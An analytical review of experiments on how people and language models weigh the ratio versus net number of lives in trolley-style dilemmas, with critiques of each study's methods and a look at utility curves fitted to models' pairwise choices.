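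Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function to the average answers. It has a weight α on civilians and a second parameter, which came out close to 2 in all three versions of the story. With that parameter set to exactly 2, the value of sparing c civilians and saving s soldiers is √(αc) + √((1 − α)s). If r stands for S/C, some algebra shows that the best available outcome saves this share of the soldiers:

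s/S = (1 − α)r/((1 − α)r + α)

The share of soldiers saved depends only on the ratio, not on the total number of soldiers. When α is 0.5, the share is r/(r + 1). This is the same formula as the ratio rule with k = 1, but here it gives the size of a compromise instead of the probability of a yes. In the baseline version α was 0.61, which gives shares of about 43 percent at a ratio of 1.17, 56 percent at 2 and 82 percent at 7.

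The extra weight on civilians explains only part of the gap between these answers and a utilitarian's. When the civilians supported the war, α fell to 0.49, so people on average valued the two groups about equally. Even then, the formula implies saving only about two thirds of the soldiers at a ratio of 2, where a utilitarian would save them all. The formula's square roots cause this difference by making each civilian more valuable as fewer are left.

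This is good evidence that people follow the ratio within the experiment, but S varied only from 2 to 7 million, and the story stated the ratio outright in terms of civilian lives lost. People who have to work out the ratio, or who compare six deaths with 6 million, might answer differently.

The answers were also highly consistent. In the baseline version, 71 percent of participants never violated GARP in the 21 scenarios, and even among those who compromised, 59 percent never did. A person can violate it up to 152 times, and simulated people who chose at random did so a median of 61 times. Guzmán and colleagues also ran a tougher comparison, drawing each simulated answer from the real answers to that scenario. These simulated people responded to the ratio as the whole group did, but no stable rule connected each one's answers, and they made a median of 45 violations.

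Guzmán and colleagues infer that people have an intuitive system that weighs moral values and picks the option that feels most right. They argue that conscious reasoning couldn't produce these results because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. But some very simple habits also satisfy GARP. Someone who always chose the midpoint would need no memory and hardly any weighing, yet would never violate GARP, apart from rounding, because the midpoint has the largest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. Most people can't have been doing this, since the average answers moved with the ratio, but a low count of violations shows only that some stable rule fits their choices.

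The consistency may also depend on asking every question in the same format. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 people in total. They found that people's ranking of two actions can reverse when researchers ask about them differently, even if the difference shouldn't matter.

### Same net benefit, different ratio

In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) directly compared the effects of the ratio of lives saved to lives lost and the net number of lives saved. In their abstract version, Harry can save a group from a terrorist attack, but his plan requires the death of one or more bystanders. Each participant read one case and rated from −5 to 5 how confident they were that Harry should go ahead. In a more concrete version, Bob can destroy a stray missile before it hits a house, but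 the explosion will kill people in the field below. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave a rating above zero.

| Saved/killed | Ratio | Net benefit | Harry's plan | Bob's missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/99 | 1.01 | 1 | 27% | – |
| 2/1 | 2 | 1 | 48%, 49% | 80% |
| 20/10 | 2 | 10 | 48% | 80% |
| 200/100 | 2 | 100 | 59% | 77% |
| 100/1 | 100 | 99 | 80% | – |

(Two separate groups answered the 2/1 case for Harry.)

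People rated 100/99 and 2/1 differently, although any rule based on net benefit alone treats them alike. The average rating was −2.23 for 100/99 and 0.11 for 2/1, a statistically significant difference. Converting the ratings to yes or no gave 27 and 48 percent, a difference that was not significant, but only about 27 people answered each case, and the conversion discards information.

People gave similar answers in the three cases with a ratio of 2, even though the net benefit rose from 1 to 100. The square-root chooser from the prediction grid would have gone from 60 percent at 2/1 to 79 percent at 20/10 and 98 percent at 200/100. Ryazanov and colleagues note that these experiments could detect only fairly large effects. The rise from 49 to 59 percent for Harry's plan might therefore be real, but the experiments would very likely have detected an effect as large as the square-root chooser's.

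Noise alone also can't explain people's answers. A noisy utilitarian would accept any net gain at least half the time, but only 27 percent wanted Harry to kill 99 people to save 100. Support for Harry's plan reaches one half when the ratio of people saved to people killed is about 2. For Bob, that point is somewhere below 1.25, since 72 percent favoured firing the rocket at that ratio in a later experiment. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that concrete detail made people more willing to act. But the stories also differ in how people die. Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, while the people in the field die as a side effect of the explosion, which is easier to justify under many moral theories.

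### Why the curve rises so slowly

Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 15 moral dilemmas to 240 students. Four versions of each dilemma varied the number of people who would benefit, from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands. Students said whether the proposed sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. As the number of people increased, the probability of judging the sacrifice acceptable rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and that of choosing it rose from 0.47 to 0.63.

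The captions of the two results tables appear to be swapped, so readers who look up these figures may find different ones. The figures labeled as showing the effect of the number of people saved (0.38 to 0.50 for judgment and 0.30 to 0.58 for choice) belong to the versions that varied how close the victim was to the student. According to the abstract, the number saved had no effect, but the results section reports a significant effect for both questions.

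In both sets of figures, the rise is small for such a large change in the benefit. If the smallest benefit was 3 lives for 1 and the largest was 500 for 1, a ratio chooser with k = 1 would go from 75 percent to nearly 100. A rise from 35 to 50 percent would require a k of only about 0.12 and a threshold of 500.

One likely reason is that the average hides differences between people. If half the students would refuse at any of these numbers and a third would accept even the smallest benefit, only the remaining sixth can respond to the change, so the average would move little even if each of them responded sharply. The answers about Harry fit this explanation. Raising the ratio from 1.01 to 2 added about 21 percentage points, while a further fiftyfold increase added only about 32, and a fifth of people were still opposed. Tassy and colleagues gave each student only one version of each dilemma,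 so their results can't show how any individual's answer would change.

People may also doubt a story's outcome even when the story states it. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, by Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, reports this finding across seven studies with 968 people. If a plan to save a thousand people sounds less likely to work than a plan to save three, people discount part of the extra benefit before weighing it.

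Ryazanov and colleagues worry instead that Tassy's experiment didn't involve a real sacrifice, because it asked people to choose which of two groups to save. But Tassy and colleagues give sacrificing one life to save five as an example of a utilitarian answer, so this objection may not apply to every dilemma in the set.

The numbers might affect how hard a decision is as well as what people decide. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, had people answer moral dilemmas while mentally occupied or short of time. They report that utilitarian answers, which require mental effort according to the standard theory, became effortless when killing one person saved 500. But Ryazanov and colleagues note that in some of these scenarios the victim would have died anyway. This makes killing him much easier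 to accept.

The wording of a dilemma can matter far more than the numbers. In *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016) kept the numbers at five and one but varied the text. The usual text described only what happens if the agent acts, and people judged whether acting was appropriate. The fuller text also described what happens if he doesn't, and people chose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. On the footbridge, 4 of 40 people chose to push the man after reading the usual text, compared with 24 of 35 after the fuller one. Across all the stories, the fuller text multiplied the odds of the utilitarian answer by about 19. Kusev and colleagues think the usual text leaves out half the information. But the new question also uses "sacrificing" for letting five people die, which blurs the distinction between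 killing and letting die that makes many people refuse to push.

### The same lives in a larger tragedy

People's reluctance to trade at low ratios may come partly from how they perceive large numbers. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice an increase in a stimulus such as brightness only when it grows by at least a fixed percentage. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) similarly found that saving a fixed number of people seems less valuable when more people are in danger, an effect they call psychophysical numbing.

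In one experiment, students considered sending a water-purification plane to refugee camps in Zaire. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They would send the plane to the small camps 93 percent of the time and to the large ones 59 percent.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that students rated the large camps lower by just as much when most of the need for water was already met as when almost none was. The danger that a little water would cause a riot in a large, desperate crowd might be a good reason to prefer a small camp, but it doesn't seem to explain this result, because the danger should be greatest in large camps that had almost no water. The researchers also excluded the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save substantially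 more people in a small camp.

Numbing leads to the same formula as the compressing chooser. Suppose a toll of n deaths feels as bad as n^a. If a is 0.5, reducing a toll from 2,000 to 1,000 is worth about eight times as much as reducing it from 99,000 to 98,000. In a sacrificial dilemma, acting reduces the toll from b to c, so its value is b^a − c^a, which is the gap the compressing chooser uses. Gustav Fechner, who built on Weber's work, proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Applied to deaths, his law turns this chooser into a ratio chooser, which responds only to the ratio b/c. The similar answers to 2/1, 20/10 and 200/100 therefore suggest that if people do compress, they do so more strongly than a square root.

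However, no single value of *a* seems to describe people. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which the perceived size of wars grew with the death toll raised to the power 0.32, so ten times the deaths made a war seem only about twice as large. When the experimenters gave the same tolls as deaths per day, the power was 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the deaths.

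Comparing options side by side also reduces numbing. Students in another experiment had $10 million to give to medical research. When they saw one disease at a time, 65 percent required a treatment to save more people if the disease killed more. The median minimum in this group was 9,000 lives saved for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The same students then ranked three treatments on one page, and 60 percent ranked them by the number of lives saved, while 16 percent ranked them by the proportion saved. A model that answers each dilemma in a fresh conversation sees one case at a time, as the students did at first.

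Psychologists disagree about why each additional death affects people less as the death toll rises. Slovic's *Valuing life* attributes this to the value function in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions, in which each further gain or loss counts for less. An article published by the British Academy attributes it to experience. Most deadly events kill few people, so a rise from 1 death to 10 moves an event past many of the others we know about, while a rise from 10,001 to 10,010 moves it past almost none. This theory predicts that people in countries with frequent mass deaths will respond differently to a medium-sized disaster than people elsewhere.

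Compression may not fully describe how people respond. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* uses the term *compassion fade* for cases in which people's compassion falls as the number of victims grows, instead of levelling off. None of the rules in the prediction grid allows for this, since they all make the sacrifice at least as attractive when it saves more people and does the same harm.

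### Likely deaths and certain deaths

Ryazanov and colleagues also varied the probability of harm separately from the probability of rescue. In the first of these experiments, with 616 people, Bob's rocket would certainly save the house, but its chance of killing the people in the field varied. The cases included a certainty of killing one person and a 1 percent chance of killing a hundred. Support for firing the rocket rose from 72 percent at an expected ratio of 1.25 to 88 percent at 5, but at a fixed expected ratio, the probability of harm made no significant difference.

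In the second experiment, with 603 people, the rocket would certainly kill someone, but the missile might have missed its target anyway. The probability of a hit strongly affected people's choices. 84 percent wanted to fire the rocket when the missile was certain to hit, but only 40 percent did when it had a 1 percent chance of hitting a group a hundred times larger.

A utilitarian who cares about the expected number of survivors would treat both kinds of uncertainty alike. The square-root chooser would too, but she would discount both. She regards a 1 percent chance of a hundred deaths as a tenth as bad as one certain death, and a 1 percent chance of saving 500 people as a tenth as good as certainly saving five. People resembled her only when the rescue was uncertain. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people see the duty not to kill as stricter than the duty to help, and so feel free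 to prefer a certain rescue.

People don't always judge uncertain harm by expected numbers alone either. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* that people judge two actions differently when both raise the probability of harm by the same amount but to different levels.

### Which rules fit people best

A noisy version of the ratio threshold fits the group averages best of the rules in the prediction grid. Strict utilitarianism and the absolute ban can describe only the minority who never change their answers, and rules based on net benefit fail the comparison between 100/99 and 2/1. But the threshold changes with the story, and the curve flattens more at high ratios than the formula allows.

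It is less clear whether individual people have thresholds. Ryazanov and colleagues argue that their results support threshold deontology, with different people setting the threshold at different ratios. However, each participant answered only one case, so the study could not observe anyone crossing a threshold. The war dilemma gives some evidence against individual thresholds. Someone who permits killing civilians once the ratio is high enough should save all the soldiers above that ratio and none below it, yet most people compromised and saved only some. This fits better with people weighing two values, each of which matters less as more of it is secured. An ordinary trolley problem offers only the two extremes, so both accounts predict a switch at some ratio, and people's answers can't show which account is right.

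Researchers also disagree about whether people who accept a sacrifice are being utilitarian. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that their answers lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook and that ordinary moral ideas explain them better. The drop in support from 100/1 to 100/99 fits his view.

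## Dilemma experiments on language models

When the numbers in a sacrificial dilemma change, people's answers mostly follow the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. The most direct test of whether language models do the same is *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, a March 2026 preprint. Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere built the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that generates dilemmas and presents each one both as text and as a picture in the style of a simple video game. They tested six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

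### Seven ratios in words and pictures

One part of the simulation varies the numbers and keeps the people neutral. It uses nine dilemmas that trade one group's lives against another's, including a runaway trolley, a vaccine policy and a car with faulty brakes. Each dilemma has eight versions, making 72 tasks. The versions differ in whether the agent harms the victims directly, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent gains by acting. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost is 1:10, 1:5, 1:2, 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 or 10:1. The models must answer each of the 2,105 samples with only yes or no, at temperature 0.

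When the models read the dilemmas as text, most of them acted more often as the ratio of people saved to people killed rose. LLaMA-3.2-90B acted in about 10 percent of cases at 1:10, where acting kills ten people for each one it saves, and in about 60 percent at 10:1. With the same dilemmas presented as pictures, with the description written inside the image, it acted in 30 to 35 percent of cases at every ratio, which is more often than with text at 1:10 and less often at 10:1.

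GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B also lost most of their sensitivity to the numbers when they saw pictures. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B kept more of its sensitivity, and Gemini-2.5-flash stayed about as sensitive as it was with text. In a third condition, the models first described each picture and copied out its text, then answered from their own notes. Their curves looked much like the text curves, so the extra detail in the scenes doesn't seem to explain why the curves were flatter with pictures.

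LLaVA-v1.6-34B's choices did not depend on the numbers, whether the dilemmas were presented as text or pictures. It chose to act about 10 percent of the time with text and nearly always with pictures, even when acting would kill ten people to save one.

The researchers suggest that pictures push models towards something like fast, intuitive thinking and bypass safety training, which relies mostly on text. The evidence that pictures bypass safety training is thin. The researchers included LLaVA as a model with little safety training, so pictures had little to bypass in its case. They also report that Gemini refused about 1 percent of text prompts and 0.5 percent of image prompts in another part of the simulation, but Gemini kept more of its sensitivity to numbers than any other model when shown pictures. A simpler explanation is that models use words less when they are part of an image. All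 six models could copy out the text in these pictures with at least 95 percent accuracy, but a model that can copy a number when told to may still not use it when answering a yes-or-no question.

All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is a leading model today. Gemini and the larger Qwen model did better, so pictures may affect newer models less.

### Are the curves rational?

The researchers call the S-shaped text curves rational and treat a steep slope as a sign of "rational utilitarian reasoning." But a strict utilitarian's curve would be a step, from never acting when one person is saved for every two killed to always acting when two are saved for each one killed. LLaMA's curve rises where a utilitarian's does, but LLaMA still declines to act about 40 percent of the time when acting would save ten people for each one killed.

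We can use the noisy ratio threshold from the prediction grid to estimate how far LLaMA's text curve is from the utilitarian step. If the curve has that shape, the two published percentages imply a k of about 0.57 and a threshold of about 4.9. LLaMA would then act half the time when it could save about five people for each one it killed. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points. People reached the same point at a ratio of about 2 in the story of Harry's plan, and below 1.25 in the story of Bob's missile.

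The percentages also mean something different from the ones in the grid. At temperature 0 a model gives more or less the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, so "60 percent" is the share of cases in which LLaMA answers yes, not the chance of a yes in any one case. Suppose a model always acts in a tenth of the dilemma versions, never acts in four tenths, and switches from no to yes in the other half, at a ratio that differs by version. Its average curve would rise smoothly from 10 to 60 percent, even if it always gave the same answer to the same case. The group averages for people have the same ambiguity. A researcher could easily resolve it for models by testing the same model at every ratio in each version and plotting each version separately.

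To measure sensitivity, the researchers gave each ratio a score called standardized net benefit, which is the net benefit when the ratio is reduced to its lowest terms. The score depends only on the ratio, so every 2:1 case scores 1, whether acting saves two people and loses one or saves four and loses two. In one of their examples, an environmental policy might kill 70 people while preventing 7 deaths. Its net benefit is −63, but its score is −9.

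They then fitted a straight line to the share of yes answers against this score and used its slope as the measure. With the same number of cases at each ratio, a strict utilitarian gets a slope of 0.071, the highest possible. Someone who refuses at 2:1 and acts only from 5:1 upwards gets 0.066. So does someone who acts at every ratio from 1:2 upwards, and so would kill two people to save one. A high slope shows that a model responds to the numbers, but it barely distinguishes a utilitarian from someone who switches at the wrong ratio.

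Merging 2/1 with 4/2 also assumes that scale makes no difference, but a test of consistency should check whether it does. The researchers also did not compare cases that have equal net benefit but different ratios. Their data may allow a small comparison, because 5/1 and 8/4 both have a net benefit of 4 and the researchers scaled the ratios up to larger groups where the story permitted it. But a dilemma with all seven ratios has 280 samples, or five for each ratio in each version, so there would be few answers to compare. The set also has no cases like 14/10, because no ratio lies between 1 and 2.

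The samples could also distort the curves. Five of the nine dilemmas cover all seven ratios, while one covers only three, so the mix of stories changes along the curve. The example of a terrorist dilemma is labeled 1:1, but its text mentions only "a crowd", so the ratio can't be determined from the text. The labels on the published examples also reverse the main text's definition of the ratio. A case that saves six people and kills three, for example, is labeled 1:2. The main text's definition is more plausible for the curves, because otherwise most of the models would favor acting most strongly when it killed the most people, but the labels are worth checking before reusing the data.

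### One person or five

Samway and colleagues tested many more models, 85 in all, on a simpler dilemma. A self-driving car with failed brakes is about to kill one of two groups, and the model must choose which group the car should save. The 640 vignettes are based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected over 40 million human judgments about such crashes. The groups differ in age, gender, social status or fitness, and some also differ in size, such as one girl against five elderly women.

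Other researchers had already given Moral Machine questions to language models, mostly to summarize their decisions as overall preferences. Such a summary can show that a model favours larger groups on average, but not whether it starts choosing the larger group at two people against one or only at five against one.

The car's dilemma is more like choosing whom to rescue than choosing whether to sacrifice someone. Somebody dies whichever group the model picks, and neither option counts as doing nothing, so a rule against killing gives no reason to save the smaller group. A reluctance to kill therefore can't explain why a model would save one person and let five die.

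Samway and colleagues use a utility score to measure how much weight a model gives to group size. The score is 0 for a model that always saves the single person and 1 for a model that always saves the larger group. Models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned before deciding and 0.64 when they decided first and explained afterwards. The second average isn't far above the 0.5 expected from random choice.

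The score combines choices between one and two people with choices between one and five. Judging by the example in its definition, it divides the extra lives a model saves by the extra lives it could have saved. A model can save one extra life in each case of the first kind and four in each case of the second. If there were equally many cases of each kind, a model that always saved five people over one but never two over one would score 4/5, or 0.8. An average of 0.79 therefore fits models that save the larger group only when the ratio is above 2, but it also fits models that pick the larger group about 79 percent of the time in both kinds of case. Separate scores for the two kinds would distinguish these explanations.

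A utilitarian might also score below 1, since she aims to maximize well-being rather than the number of people saved. She could save one boy instead of two elderly men because he probably has more years left than both of them combined. But this can't explain much of the shortfall, because the score was only slightly higher in vignettes about gender (0.82) than in those about age (0.78).

The most likely explanation for some of the weaker models' low utility scores is that their answers barely depended on the content of the options. Samway and colleagues also asked each question with the two groups in the opposite order, and the models that then chose a different group were mostly the same ones that had low utility scores. A model that always answers "A" will score about 0.5 regardless of what the options are.

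Training affected the scores. Samway and colleagues compared six models that deliberate before answering with their closest ordinary counterparts, and all six scored higher. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58, while a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.87. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same change raised the score from 0.74 to 0.99. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better, also raised scores, for example from 0.80 to 0.88 in Tülu 3 70B. The newest models in the study came out in spring 2025, and several scored above 0.9. Today's models would probably almost always save five people over one, so their scores on this test would differ little.

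### What the models gave as reasons

Samway and colleagues focused mainly on how models justify their choices. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the stated reasons into 16 types. Eight count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone as morally equal. Subtracting the deontological share from the consequentialist share gives a gap between −1 and 1.

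The gap averaged 0.05 when the models reasoned first and 0.23 when they decided first. The models sounded more consequentialist when they decided first, even though they saved the larger group less often in that condition.

The labels may partly explain this result. The scheme classifies saving the person who contributed most to society in the past as consequentialist, although the car's choice cannot affect past contributions. It classifies treating all individuals as equals as deontological, although this is also why utilitarians consider the number of people saved. Models that cited equal treatment more often before deciding also tended to save the larger group more often.

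Samway and colleagues also found that every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size and more consequentialist reasons when they weren't. They conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. A single rule could produce the same pattern, though. A utilitarian choosing between one man and one woman, and knowing nothing else about them, can't decide by counting lives. She might well say that both lives matter equally and choose at random. Their scheme classifies both of those reasons as deontological, so she would appear to switch theories whenever the numbers were tied.

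Newer models also sometimes give reasons that don't match their verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models from five companies to name the ethical framework behind each answer. GPT-5.5 called its decision to pull the lever utilitarian, but one of its reasons was that diverting the trolley treats the lone worker less directly as a means than some other trolley cases do, which would not matter to a utilitarian.

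### Five for one in four stories

If the numbers stay the same and the story changes, a utilitarian's answer stays the same too. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested this on ten small and medium-sized models, the largest of which has 26 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 90 dilemmas. Four of them trade one life for five:

- pull a lever to divert a trolley
- push a large person off a footbridge
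- throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat
- kill a healthy patient for his organs

In some runs, the researchers gave the model a ranked list of rules and told it to follow them strictly. The utilitarian list put minimising harm to humans first.

All ten models pulled the lever in over 90 percent of runs. In the footbridge case, nine of the ten chose not to push in more than half of the runs, even when given the utilitarian list. Singh and colleagues report that the models stopped following the list altogether in the lifeboat and transplant cases.

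These models got the same sum right at the lever, and the prompt stated the utilitarian rule, so their failure to push can't be due to hard arithmetic or a missing rule. The safest conclusion is that their answers at the lever came from a rule that also depends on how the victim dies.

Singh and colleagues also suggest that models are worse at comparing amounts of harm than at obeying simple prohibitions. Most of the models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 for following a list of rules that puts a ban on direct harm first, and between 0.72 and 0.93 for following the utilitarian list. But Singh and colleagues warn in their methods section that scores for different lists aren't comparable, because the lists contain different numbers and kinds of rules. The utilitarian list also sometimes requires the model to kill someone directly, and reluctance to do that would lower the score even if the model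 compared the amounts of harm perfectly.

Refusals account for little of this, except in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers counted a refusal as doing nothing. Nine of the models refused less than 2.6 percent of prompts, but gpt-oss-20b refused 19 percent overall and 28.9 percent of the medical prompts.

A model that would pull the lever but not push the man gives the same answers as Thomson and most of the people she asked. Those answers depart from utilitarianism, but they may be consistent. They would be inconsistent if they depended on something that can't be defended as morally relevant.

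One candidate is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as evidence that language models have a strong omission bias in moral dilemmas and that training them as chatbots can cause it. Omission bias is a bias by utilitarian standards, but the label is disputed because many deontologists think killing is worse than letting die.

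Researchers can measure a leaning towards acting or doing nothing by testing ratios on both sides of 1:1. Someone who cares only about which group survives will act at 1:10 exactly as often as she fails to act at 10:1, so her percentages for acting in the two cases add up to 100. In the Moral Dilemma Simulation, LLaMA's percentages add up to about 70 with text, a clear leaning towards doing nothing, while LLaVA's add up to nearly 200 with pictures, a leaning towards acting. A habit of answering "no" or "yes" would produce the same totals, since "yes" always meant acting in these prompts. A researcher could separate the two explanations by wording half the questions so that "yes" means doing nothing.

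### The same case in other words

Rewording a single case can matter as much as changing the story. A 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't deliberate before it answers. To check this result, Himmelreich tested GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage of the 100 replies for each entry that were a clear yes.

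| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

The original prompt names the trolley problem and requests advice but never mentions five people or one, so the model has to recall the numbers. GPT-4o answered yes in 14 percent of its replies and refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent. When the prompt described the scene, GPT-4o answered yes every time.

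Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, because they disappeared when he asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. But they also disappeared in the described version, which still asks for advice. GPT-4o seems to refuse only when the prompt both asks for advice and lacks the description.

Himmelreich concludes that all four models share a utilitarian default on the trolley problem. This is a fair description of their answers in the lever case, but it doesn't show that they are utilitarians, because GPT-4o never agreed to push the man off the footbridge to save the same five lives. GPT-4o-mini's answers are hard to interpret because it said yes in the lever case even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Its scores of 100 in the table may therefore reflect a bias toward the word "Yes".

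The results also varied by date. On March 5, 2026, 30 percent of GPT-4o's 1,000 replies to the original lever prompt were yes. Nine days later, the same version gave that answer to the same prompt 14 percent of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the safety filters around the model. If a researcher had asked about sacrificing one person to save five on the first date and ten to save fourteen on the second, the drop would have looked like an effect of the numbers.

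The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 scenarios, including ten pairs with the same meaning but different wording. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. However, Madur always asked for the answer in one fixed format and kept the question the same within each pair, whereas GPT-4o's large swing came from changing the question or leaving out the description.

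Madur mainly compared instant answers with reasoning mode in the same model. Reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek and 9 percent for Qwen. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Madur took only three replies per scenario, and in some conditions the three disagreed in as many as 7 of 100 scenarios. Claude also reasoned very little, averaging 33 tokens per answer against Qwen's 2,639, so its 1 percent is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

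Only 15 of the 100 scenarios are trolley problems, and the set has no series in which the numbers change step by step. All five models agreed that pulling the lever to save five people is permissible. They disagreed on 21 scenarios, including versions of the footbridge problem, so models in 2026 still differ on whether to treat the footbridge like the lever when the numbers are the same.

### The numbers compared with everything else

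The next table sets the effect of the numbers beside the effects of other changes.

| What changed | Model | Share of cases or replies in which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, from 1:10 to 10:1, in text | LLaMA-3.2-90B | 10% to 60% |
| Ratio, from 1:10 to 10:1, in pictures | LLaMA-3.2-90B | 30–35% throughout |
| Text to pictures, at any ratio | LLaVA-v1.6-34B | about 10% to nearly 100% |
| Lever to footbridge, at 5/1 | nine of ten small models | over 90% to under 50% |
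| Description added, lever, at 5/1 | GPT-4o | 14% to 100% |
| Description added, footbridge, at 5/1 | o3-mini | 2% to 71% |
| Nine days' delay, lever, at 5/1 | GPT-4o | 30% to 14% |

A hundredfold change in the ratio moved LLaMA's answers by 50 percentage points. Adding a description moved GPT-4o's by 86 points without changing the numbers. These results don't establish that wording affects answers more than numbers do, because they come from different models and some of the rows are the most extreme results in their studies. Much of GPT-4o's change also came from refusals, which aren't judgments about how many people should die.

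Comparisons within one model are fairer, and the Moral Dilemma Simulation allows two. The first compares the effects of numbers and intended harm on LLaMA. In the text version, raising the ratio of people saved to people harmed from 1:10 to 10:1 increased LLaMA's odds of acting (the chance that it acts divided by the chance that it doesn't) from 1/9 to 3/2, a factor of 13.5. In another part of the simulation, where the groups are equal in size, making the harm a means instead of a side effect cut the odds by about a third. Halving the number of people saved would have about the same effect, if each doubling of the ratio multiplies the odds by the same factor. A hundredfold change in the ratio therefore affects LLaMA's choices much more than the distinction between means and side effects, the best known in the trolley literature, but most dilemmas vary the numbers far less.

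The second comparison comes from 10,240 trolley cases in which the researchers varied the ratio together with the race, gender and profession of the people involved. They trained a separate program to predict each model's answers and measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions. When Qwen3-VL-8B worked from its own captions, the numbers contributed about 22 percent and the characters' traits 58 percent. When it worked from pictures, the numbers contributed less than 5 percent and the traits 95 percent. A utilitarian might consider a doctor's future patients, but would not consider anyone's race. These percentages depend on which features the researchers chose to vary, but a model that gives traits this much weight can't be counting lives consistently.

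Some rows of the table are stronger evidence of inconsistency than others. A moral rule can treat the lever and footbridge cases differently, but hardly any could justify a different answer because the dilemma was presented as a picture or nine days later. When changes like these move the whole response curve up or down, the model has no single exchange rate between lives saved and lives lost, but at best a separate one for each format.

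None of these experiments compares 2/1 with 14/10, the pair that best separates a chooser who follows the ratio from one who follows the net benefit. Himmelreich's prompts and the four matched stories in *CORDA* use only five and one. In the unequal groups that Samway and colleagues describe, one side is a single person, so the ratio and the net benefit rise together. The Moral Dilemma Simulation merges the cases that could have separated the effects of ratio and net benefit. A direct test would need only one story, a few number pairs and about 100 replies to each. It would be cheap, since Madur's 3,000 calls to five current models cost about $30.

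## Utility curves fitted to models' pairwise choices

Researchers can also study how a model weighs numbers without posing a dilemma. They ask it which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a set of values that would explain the answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models. In the part of the study that varied quantities, the value a model placed on N units of something, such as N people saved, often rose with the logarithm of N. A logarithmic curve plus noise gives the ratio rule from the prediction grid, so this result could settle the question the dilemma experiments left open.

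### From choices to utilities

The outcomes are short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." The researchers show a model two of them, labelled A and B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tell it to reply only with a letter. They ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, usually at temperature 1. If the model picks the kayak in 16 of the 20 replies, they record an 80 percent preference for it.

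The main set has 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. With the default settings, Mazeika and colleagues ask about roughly 9,000 of these pairs. They start with a random selection and fit utilities to the answers, then add pairs whose outcomes look close in utility and have rarely been compared, and fit again.

The fitting step uses a random-utility model, which assumes that the value of an outcome varies from one reply to the next. In the version they chose, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the values of each outcome follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

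P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. Each outcome's fitted mean is its utility. Mazeika and colleagues stress that they use "utility" in the decision theorist's sense, not as a synonym for utilitarianism. In that sense, even someone who doesn't care about other people's welfare can have a utility function.

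To study quantities, the researchers pick a "good", such as people from Japan saved from terminal illness. They work out the utility of several amounts N and fit the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

Because ln 1 is zero, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope, a, measures how much the number of people saved matters, and each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3a to the utility.

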